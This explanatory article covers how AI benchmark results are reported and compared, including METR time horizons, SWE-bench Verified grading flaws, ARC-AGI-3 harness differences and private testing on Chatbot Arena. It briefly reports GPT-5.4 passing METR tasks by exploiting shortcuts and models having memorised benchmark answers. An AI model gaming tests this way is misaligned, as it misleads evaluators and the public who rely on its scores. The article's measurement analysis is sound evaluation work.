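# How AI developers and outside evaluators report benchmark results, and what outsiders can check

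## What is a benchmark result, and what does it mean to publish only part of one?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a benchmark result is one AI model's score on it under particular conditions. Developers, the companies that train AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), run benchmarks on their own systems. Outside evaluators, which are organisations separate from the developer, also test models or review the developer's evidence. Both often publish only part of what they measured, such as a few chosen scores, a range, a verdict in words, or a report with evidence removed. Customers, governments and people who forecast AI progress have to work from this partial information.

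In May 2026, for example, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI agents, published a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. The 95% confidence interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's article *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* (2026).

METR introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its staff time skilled people on a set of tasks, run a model on the same tasks, and fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time:

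$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human expert, *β* sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the predicted chance of success is one half. A horizon of 16 hours therefore describes how hard the work is, measured by the time a human expert needs to do it. People often misread it as the time a model can run unattended. METR corrects this on the page with its running chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

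The 2025 paper reported a figure of around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, so Mythos Preview was clearly far ahead of it, but the size of the lead is uncertain. METR tested Mythos Preview in March 2026, thirteen months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release. Growth from 50 minutes to 8.5 hours, the low end of the interval, would mean a doubling about every four months, while growth to 55 hours, the high end, would mean a doubling about every two. Because the interval starts well below 16 hours, "at least 16 hours" is a weaker claim than it sounds. If a later model also came out at "at least 16 hours", nobody could tell from the two figures which was better. Outsiders also could not repeat the test exactly, because METR had an early version of the model and keeps some of its tasks private.

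### Who wants what from a result

A developer wants results that make its model look worth using and sometimes that support a claim that the model is safe enough to release. These results matter commercially. Lawrence Chan observed in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024) that people use launch-day numbers to decide which developer is ahead and which model to use.

Outside evaluators have a different audience. METR says its purpose is to inform the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, though it depends on the companies it assesses for model access and free usage. Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour. Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs benchmarks and collects scores from elsewhere. The British and American governments set up institutes partly to test models that developers submit voluntarily. The Logic reported in 2024 that eight major developers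 had agreed to let the British institute check their models before launch, but that the institute then had trouble getting access.

The owners of a benchmark want it to keep distinguishing stronger models from weaker ones, which is currently hard. In Epoch AI's podcast episode *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, one speaker estimated that most benchmarks last only months before saturation, when the best models all score too high for the test to distinguish them. Owners also worry that developers will train on the questions, so some keep a held-out set that no developer sees. The roles overlap. Epoch, for example, owns a benchmark of unsolved mathematics problems and built another, on long coding tasks, with METR.

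Forecasters want a long series of results from tests run the same way. When some are missing, they estimate the missing ones from other evidence. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Mythos Preview's time horizon probably exceeds 40 hours, because Anthropic had reported that the model completed two of three AI research tasks that would take a human expert longer than that. Three tasks are weak evidence, since a model with only a 30% chance of passing each would still pass two or more about one time in five.

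Benchmark results appear in several kinds of document. A launch post announces a model, usually with a table comparing its scores with those of rival models. A system card is a longer document that the developer publishes with the model, describing its tests, abilities and risks. Some developers also write risk reports, which can cover models that customers will never use. Evaluators publish their own reports, and leaderboards such as METR's chart or Epoch's Benchmarking Hub gather many models' scores in one place.

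More than one organization may handle a finding before it is published. For METR's summary on Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), Anthropic provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had a chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final text for the system card.

### What a score consists of

A percentage means little unless the reader knows how it was produced. The table below defines the items a reader needs to interpret it, with METR's time-horizon test as the example. Most of the details come from METR's chart page, and the task count comes from METR's announcement of its current task suite (2026).

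| Item | What it is | METR's time-horizon test |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact snapshot under test; developers often update a model without changing its name | "Claude Mythos Preview (early)" |
| Task set | The tasks the model attempted, and the edition of the benchmark they belong to | Time Horizon 1.1: 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity |
| Harness | The software around the model during the test: its tools, memory, prompts and retry rules | One of several, which METR picks and adjusts on a separate small set of tasks |
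| Trials | The number of complete attempts at each task, and the rule for combining them | Six attempts per task |
| Grader | Whatever decides whether an attempt succeeded: a program, another model or a person | Automatic scoring, with human review of runs that look like cheating |
| Compute spent | The processing a model may use on an attempt, often a cap on tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes) | A token and time limit for each run |
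| Statistical uncertainty | How far the score might move if someone repeated the test with similar tasks | A 95% confidence interval |

A benchmark score depends on the rule for combining repeated trials of each task, which is easy to overlook. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The same runs can be accurately reported as a score of roughly 50% if the trials are averaged, about 67% if a task counts as solved when any attempt succeeds, or about 33% if every attempt must succeed.

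Uncertainty matters most when two scores are close. *What information should AI evaluators share?* (2026), a guide from Canada's innovation department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. A rival with 87 correct answers has an interval of about 79% to 92%. Since the two intervals overlap, ISED argues, there may be no statistical reason to think the rival better. This is slightly too pessimistic, because both models answered the same questions, and a question-by-question comparison can detect a difference that overlapping intervals hide. But that comparison requires each model's result on every question, not just the two overall percentages.

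### Ways of publishing part of a result

A partial result lacks some of these items, or lacks the other scores and evidence that a reader would need to judge it. The most obvious case is an omitted benchmark. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-4o in 2024 included only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3 earlier that year. Chan wondered whether GPT-4o did worse than Claude on the missing ones, but could not tell from the post. Gaps can also have innocent reasons. METR has listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a published horizon, and it attributes its incomplete coverage to limited capacity.

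Sometimes a developer reports a benchmark score after running only some of the tasks. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, because of infrastructure problems. Because the count is public, readers can work out that the missing 23 problems make up 4.6% of the set, so the score on all 500 could lie anywhere in a range 4.6 percentage points wide.

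Missing conditions are harder to spot. In the GPT-4o post, OpenAI reported that the model scored 88.7% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The caption mentioned that GPT-4o had been prompted to reason step by step, but not that the rival models in the same comparison had answered without such a prompt. Chan noted that GPT-4o scored 87.2% under the rivals' conditions.

An aggregate score published without its components combines many benchmarks into one figure. Anthropic's capabilities index, the AECI, is one such aggregate, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes it as Anthropic's version of an index by Epoch. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put an unreleased "Model 2" only 1.5 points ahead of Claude Mythos 5 on the AECI, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) estimates as about a month of progress. Mowshowitz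 guessed that the index understated the model's abilities, because Anthropic had built Model 2 for internal work and had not bothered with a range of general skills. Readers can't test that guess from the total alone, but scores on the separate benchmarks would help a great deal.

From a bound, such as METR's for Mythos Preview, the reader learns only whether the true value is probably above or below a figure. An evaluator may instead give a verdict in words, with no figure. METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but METR's summary on Claude Mythos 5 (2026) gives no scores. METR judged the model "likely unable to fully and reliably automate R&D" for frontier projects that span multiple weeks.

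METR's work with Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 involved redacted evidence, anonymised models and delayed release. On November 5 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. By contrast, METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which four developers took part, that no redaction had mattered to its conclusions except where noted. The November report also used labels such as "Model 3 Early" in place of model names. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) tried to work out from the dates on METR's graph how these models related to public ones. On November 9 METR's summary on Claude Mythos 5.2 (2026) identified "Model 3 Early" as the snapshot of that model METR had tested before release. The summary's observations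 dated from September 23 and were 47 days old when published.

### Understanding, reproducing and comparing

How much an omission matters depends on whether the reader wants to understand a claim, reproduce a result, or compare results. Understanding a claim means knowing what the evaluator measured and how much confidence the measurement deserves. Reproducing a result means getting the same result again. Comparing results means setting one beside an earlier result, or another model's, and attributing any difference to the models.

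Understanding a result requires the least information. METR's sentence about Mythos 5 is clear enough, though the reader has to take METR's word for it. ISED's checklist, which ranges from the purpose of a test to the evaluator's conflicts of interest, primarily helps readers understand results.

Reproducing a result can mean redoing the calculation or redoing the test. Redoing the calculation requires the results for each task, which METR publishes for its time-horizon chart along with its analysis code. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used this data to recompute the horizons of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes turned out to be hardly any harder for models than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes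 to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Another re-analysis, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), examined the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons were much less robust, since a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. It is also unclear whether the right correction would raise or lower horizons. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, but METR estimates in its note on modelling assumptions (2026) that correcting for noise in task lengths would cut the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the cut could be anywhere from zero to 60%. METR may also have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test for without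 more data, which they requested from METR.

An independent rerun, in which someone else repeats the test from the start, requires the tasks, the harness and the same version of the model, not just data.

Two results can be clear and correct but still not comparable. METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, and its estimates shifted, mostly because of the new tasks and random noise. The doubling times calculated above for Mythos Preview mix the two suites, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes come from the older one. In March METR corrected a mistake in its analysis that had affected its measurements. In November it published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), for which it added far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows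 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Anyone who adds new figures to the old series has to check which suite each one comes from. Scores from different testers are even harder to compare. Epoch's method for combining many benchmarks into one index, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), draws partly on scores from outside sources, which generally do not use the same harness for every model.

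A comparison can also be informative when outsiders cannot reproduce the results. METR reported that Mythos 5 generally outperformed an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview on its 38 hard tasks. Because METR tested both models, readers can rank them with some confidence. METR did not publish the size of the gap, which forecasters need to estimate the rate of progress.

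## How much can unreported test conditions change a score?

Some test conditions barely affect a score, while others can move it by more than 30 percentage points, depending largely on the kind of benchmark. Epoch AI found that four public programs for running GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, each used different prompt wording and settings. It then tried several prompts and temperatures (a setting for how random the output is) on gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeat runs with identical settings varied about as much, so changing the prompt and temperature may have had no effect.

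Benchmarks on which a model uses tools over many steps are much more sensitive. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark that developers routinely reported in launch posts from 2024. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real issue that someone filed about open-source Python software. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to produce a change that passes tests it cannot see. Three developers ran it as follows:

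| Models | Tasks | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 489 | A command line, a file editor and a planning tool |
| Claude 4 | 500 | No planning tool; reasoning switched off |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 500 | Apparently the Claude 4 setup; average of 5 trials |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 500 | Reasoning switched on; average of 25 trials |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 | 500 | Maximum reasoning effort; average of 5 trials |
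| o3-mini and later models (OpenAI) | 477 | Average of 4 trials, where OpenAI gave details |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | Apparently 500 | A command line, file operations and a submit tool; average of 10 trials |

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 put scores from several of these setups in one table. Some differences between the setups matter much more than others.

### Which tasks the model attempted

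Suppose a model solves 380 of OpenAI's 477 tasks, or 79.7%. If it would have failed all 23 missing tasks, its score on the full benchmark would be 380 out of 500, or 76.0%. If it would have solved them all, the score would be 403 out of 500, or 80.6%. In general, for a model that solves *s* of the *m* tasks it attempts, out of *N* in the benchmark:

$$\frac{s}{N} \le \text{full score} \le \frac{s + (N - m)}{N}$$

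Neither extreme is likely. A model that solved 12 of the 23 missing tasks would score 78.4%. OpenAI left the tasks out because of infrastructure problems, so 79.7% is a reasonable estimate unless tasks that are hard to run are also usually hard to solve. Still, a 4.6-point range is wide for this benchmark. The best published score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

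Outside testers drop tasks too. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page lists the 484 tasks that Epoch could validate on its own infrastructure. If every tester published its results task by task, anyone could remove this difference by rescoring all the models on the tasks they had in common.

### The harness and the connection to the model

Epoch AI judges that the harness affects scores more than any other choice the tester makes. On SWE-benchVerified, changing only the harness changed the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Both differences are larger than the six months of progress described above. Anthropic removed the planning tool and turned off reasoning for Claude 4, so it is impossible to tell from the two headline scores how much of the change since Claude 3.7 Sonnet came from the model. Epoch's own scores from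 before and after February 2026 aren't directly comparable either, because it significantly upgraded its harness that month.

Testers usually send requests to a model through an API, an interface between programs, and the choice of API can also affect the score. OpenAI has reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer API. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own API and the standard format that most providers support.

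Many companies host the same open model, and its score can depend on which host the tester uses. Epoch ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosts, and every model's results varied by host. Some hosts cut answers short or returned nothing. One never received the setting for reasoning effort, so the model performed the same at three supposedly different levels. In this experiment, Epoch retried each failed request up to three times and then marked the question wrong. For its public leaderboard, it normally resolves such errors before reporting a score. Both policies are defensible, but a reader who sees only a percentage can't tell whether failed requests were counted as wrong answers.

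### Repeated trials

The gap between averaging a model's trials and counting any success can grow quickly with the number of attempts. On a task that the model solves 30% of the time, the probability of at least one success in eight independent attempts is

$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^8 = 1 - 0.7^8 \approx 0.94$$

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each task in a benchmark on any independent attempt. It would be expected to score 30% if its attempts are averaged, but about 94% if one success in eight attempts is enough. If the model instead always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest, it scores 30% either way. Nobody can convert one kind of score into the other without knowing the model's success rate on each task.

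Some testers use voting, in which the model answers each question many times and its most common answer counts. Voting raises the score on questions where the right answer is the model's most common one and lowers it where a wrong answer is more common. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, OpenAI took the vote over 64 attempts for its o1 model and over 8 for o3. By GPT-5 it had apparently dropped voting and added tools. A footnote to the GPT-5 results warned against directly comparing scores with and without tools.

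More attempts usually take more computing, too. In December 2024 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, tested o3 with 6 samples per task and again with 1,024, which took 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the score rose from 75.7% to 87.5%.

Averaging is different, because the number of trials affects only the precision of the result. Even the precision improves less than one might expect. For a model that scores 80% on a single run of 500 tasks, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in a score) is

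$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 0.018$$

or about 1.8 points. Most of this error usually comes from the choice of tasks: another 500 tasks of the same kind would have been slightly easier or harder. Extra trials on the same tasks cannot remove that part. With *n* tasks and *k* trials of each, the standard error becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(V + \frac{W}{k}\right)}$$

where *V* measures how much the model's success rate varies from task to task, and *W* how much its results vary between attempts at the same task. If every task is one that the model either always or never solves, *W* is zero and the error stays at 1.8 points forever. Suppose instead that the model always solves 350 of the tasks, solves 100 of them half the time and never solves the other 50. Then *V* is 0.11 and *W* is 0.05. The standard error falls from 1.8 points with one trial to 1.55 with five and 1.50 with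 25, and no number of trials would bring it below 1.48.

Extra trials help more if the goal is only to measure how the model would do on these particular 500 tasks. In the same example, the error from random variation between runs is 1.0 point with one trial, 0.4 with five and 0.2 with 25. So Anthropic's moves from 5 trials to 25 and back matter little. They would not raise or lower a score on average, whereas the changes to tools and reasoning could.

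### The grader

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, partly because the hidden tests often rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 tasks that o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the task description left out.

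One task, for example, requires a change to Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description doesn't mention that name. A programmer who fixes the problem correctly but gives the function a different name will fail the tests.

OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 had struggled with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But 82 tasks are 16.4% of all 500. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%, not far above the 80.9% the best model had reached. Above 83.6%, a higher score would increasingly show that a model could guess what the tests required or had seen the answers.

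OpenAI found evidence that models had been exposed to some SWE-bench Verified tasks during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, which accounted for 6.2 points on the full benchmark. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning included the software release that had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact wording from the problem, for at least some tasks. OpenAI did not estimate how many points this exposure added, and the number could easily differ between models. It now recommends a different benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, because the same probing found fewer and milder cases there.

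Grading can also be too lenient. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had passed some tasks by exploiting shortcuts, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Epoch AI warns that when another model does the grading, the choice of that model can noticeably affect the score.

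### Reasoning effort and computing budget

Scores can depend on the cap on tokens and, for many current models, on a reasoning effort setting that controls how much they think before they act. When Britain's AI Security Institute raised its cap from 10 million to 100 million tokens on a simulated network used to test hacking skills, performance improved by up to 59%. OpenAI notes that performance was still improving at the highest budget, so the test did not establish the best the models could do.

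The effect of reasoning effort can depend on the harness. ARC-AGI-3, the newest ARC Prize benchmark, consists of simple two-dimensional games without instructions. A model must work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at six levels of effort on two harnesses. The scores and costs below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, with costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

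| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

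Scores varied by 45 points across reasoning effort settings on the Standard harness, but by about 3 points on the Provider Adapter. On the Standard harness, a little reasoning led to a lower score than none. Maximum effort cost the least on both harnesses, perhaps because a model wastes fewer moves once it has worked out how to play a game.

### Two valid scores for GPT-6.2 Astra

ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-6.2, OpenAI's next version of Astra, at 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026. Faisal (2026) points out in *ARC Prize 2026* that the model achieved this score with the Provider Adapter. It scored 70.3% on the Standard harness, according to the ARC Prize announcement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

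The two harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember. On the Standard harness, the model keeps the notes it chooses to carry forward but loses its private reasoning after each action. The Provider Adapter preserves that reasoning and condenses the earlier part of the conversation when it grows too long (compaction). ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model performs with the memory features its developer built for it. Someone choosing a product would mostly care about the Provider Adapter score, while the Standard score is often more useful for tracking progress across developers. Standard scores also still have room to rise. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 7.6 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the Standard harness, whereas GPT-6 Astra's Provider Adapter score was already near the maximum.

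The choice of harness can reverse a ranking. On the results page, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 97.72%, slightly behind GPT-6.2. On the Standard harness, it leads with 79%, a score Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

A score can mislead readers who don't know which harness produced it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says results may come from either harness, but its results page lists one score per model without naming the harness. It lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78%, from the Standard harness, and GPT-6, released less than two months later, at 99.95%. The opening of OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, also gives a score of 99.9% without mentioning the harness. On the Standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. This is an eightfold improvement under the same conditions, so the headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness,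 not the model* overstates the harness's role.

### The developers' case for their own harnesses

OpenAI had objected to the Standard harness before GPT-6 came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game afresh after every action. The harness also discarded the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model gradually lost its record of earlier moves. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

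OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and runs them that way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. A harness that removes this reasoning therefore tests the model under conditions it wasn't trained for and that customers rarely encounter. In its guidance to evaluators two months earlier, OpenAI had accepted the use of a shared harness to compare models, but warned that such a harness can understate what a model can do.

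According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that standard settings without provider-specific features keep comparisons fair. Epoch AI worries more generally that a tester who adjusts the harness for each model may end up tuning it to the benchmark. That concern is serious when a developer writes special tools for a test, but less so here, because OpenAI switched on two general features that it already used in its products.

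A common interface may also favor some models over others. The Decoder described an unresolved dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had. If it had, the common interface put one company's models at a disadvantage.

Test conditions also matter when comparing models with people. With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the Provider Adapter matches their situation more closely. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run its own programs. Astra built maze solvers and other small tools for individual games. The human players had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance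 of the model and its tools.

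## Which results do developers show, and do they hold up when others rerun them?

A published score can be accurate and still mislead if the developer picked it from many because it looked good. Suppose two developers with equally good models run the same 20 benchmarks, and the models' scores on each differ only by chance. Either developer could then publish an accurate table of about ten benchmarks with its own model ahead on all of them. Rerunning the tests shows whether the scores are accurate, but an outsider has to know what else the developer measured to judge whether they are a fair sample.

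### Which benchmarks appear in launch announcements

In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded every benchmark they found in the main announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. The developers, which included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and four Chinese companies, together highlighted 231 benchmarks.

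Few of these benchmarks were widely used. Of the total, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's releases, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in a single release. The most common, the 2025 edition of the AIME mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements analysed. The tenth most common, a translated version of the MMLU exam, appeared in 24.5%. If developers had chosen benchmarks independently, two announcements picked at random would both have included AIME 2025 about 22% of the time, and the translated MMLU about 6% of the time. Developers of similar models tend to choose similar benchmarks, so the chance of overlap is usually higher for two close rivals.

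There are legitimate reasons for some of this variety. The 139 models include ones that generate images, audio or video, which need their own tests, and 28.1% of the benchmarks weren't released until 2025. Developers also favor different benchmarks. MMMU, a set of questions that combine text and images, ranked second among Western developers and 30th among Chinese ones. LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, ranked first for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and 14th for closed ones.

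Developers also describe the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench's creators present it as a coding test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that featured it did. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have listed it under reasoning. xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence", and Alibaba has filed it under "text". Two developers' reasoning scores may therefore come from different kinds of test, such as one on coding and one on science.

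Criticism of a benchmark did not seem to stop developers from reporting results on it. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation, reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of that benchmark's appearances in the 2025 announcements came after this review. Developers had also helped to create 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' results.

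Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks largely to tell a story of progress. Their data fit that conclusion but can't show that any developer hid a bad score, because they cover only the results developers chose to highlight and exclude system cards, which often contain more. Developers can have many scores to choose from. In 2026, Anthropic gave METR 212 benchmark scores for Claude Mythos 5.1, close to the total number of benchmarks that all 11 developers highlighted in 2025.

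### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Developers can choose among versions of a model as well as among benchmarks. The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that later became LMArena and then Arena. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that model *A* beats model *B* depends only on the gap between their scores:

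$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(s_A - s_B)/400}}$$

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of votes, and one with a 20-point lead about 53%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that developers could enter several unreleased versions of a model on Arena's leaderboard under anonymous labels, see each one's score, and have only the released version's score published. Between January and March 2025, it identified 27 private versions from Meta, tested before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had 43 when Arena's separate leaderboard for models that read images is included. Academic labs had none. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

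Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so they tested the effect with their own models. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

### How much the best of many gains from luck

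Suppose a developer enters *N* versions that are all equally good, with a true score of *μ*. Each measured score is *μ* plus a chance error, which follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*. The best measured score stays below *μ* + *xσ* only if all *N* scores do. The probability of that is Φ(*x*) multiplied by itself *N* times, where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a single score stays below that level. For ten versions this probability falls to one half at *x* = 1.50, and for 27 versions at *x* = 1.95. The expected value of the best score is slightly higher than these midpoints:

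$$E[\text{best}] = \mu + \sigma \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, N \, \varphi(x) \, \Phi(x)^{N-1} \, dx$$

Here *φ* is the height of the bell curve. The integral is 1.54 for ten versions and 2.00 for 27, so the best of 27 equally good versions scores, on average, two standard deviations too high.

What that means in Arena points depends on the number of votes. Against evenly matched opponents, and ignoring ties, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a standard error after *n* votes of

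$$\sigma \approx \frac{2 \times 400}{\ln 10 \times \sqrt{n}} \approx \frac{347}{\sqrt{n}}$$

| Equally good versions tested | Expected excess, in standard deviations | Excess with 1,000 votes each | Excess with 3,000 votes each | Excess with 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points | 5 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points | 7 points |
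| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points | 8 points |

The two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B had 95% confidence intervals of roughly ±21 points, or a standard error of about 11. With errors that large, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about one time in four, so the gap between the copies was unremarkable. But the leaderboard was so crowded that a gap this size was enough to move a model several places, even though it hardly affects how often the model wins.

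The same multipliers apply to ordinary benchmarks. In the earlier example of a 500-task benchmark, scores varied randomly between runs, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point, so a developer that ran the test ten times and published the best score would gain about 1.5 points.

In practice the versions differ in quality, and this makes luck less important. If their true scores have a standard deviation of *τ*, and *c* is the multiplier from the second column of the table, the part of the winner's score that comes from luck is

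$$\frac{c \, \sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}}$$

If a developer tests 27 versions whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and chance error adds a standard deviation of 11, the top scorer is expected to land 46 points above the average version. About 35 of those points reflect a real difference, and the other 11 are luck.

### Arena's reply and its later rules

Much of the dispute between Arena and Singh and colleagues is about this distinction between real improvement and luck. Singh and colleagues simulated private testing and found large gains, but they reported the size inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten versions in a summary of findings and about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text. Arena replied that the result depended on a spread of scores that Singh and colleagues had picked arbitrarily. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena added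 that helping developers find their best version is part of a benchmark's job. Arena's own simulation, which started from real votes, found a gain of about 11 points from luck after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The table above gives 14 for the same case, so Arena's estimate is plausible. New votes after release also reduce the effect of luck on the score.

Arena was probably right about the size of the statistical error, but its first reply did not address the scores that stay private, which disappointed the programmer Simon Willison (2025). He thought that letting companies quietly drop their weaker entries encourages them to game the leaderboard and hides how well they are really doing. If 26 of 27 versions scored poorly, that would be useful to know even if the 27th earned its score.

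Private testing also gives a developer more data. When Singh and colleagues tested three versions instead of one, the share of Arena's prompts that they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They then trained models on different data mixtures and found that raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% lifted the win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a model as the judge, so the gain might not carry over to human voters. That is a fair reason to doubt the exact figure, but ArenaHard scores track Arena's closely, and practice on real users' prompts probably helps at least a little with those users.

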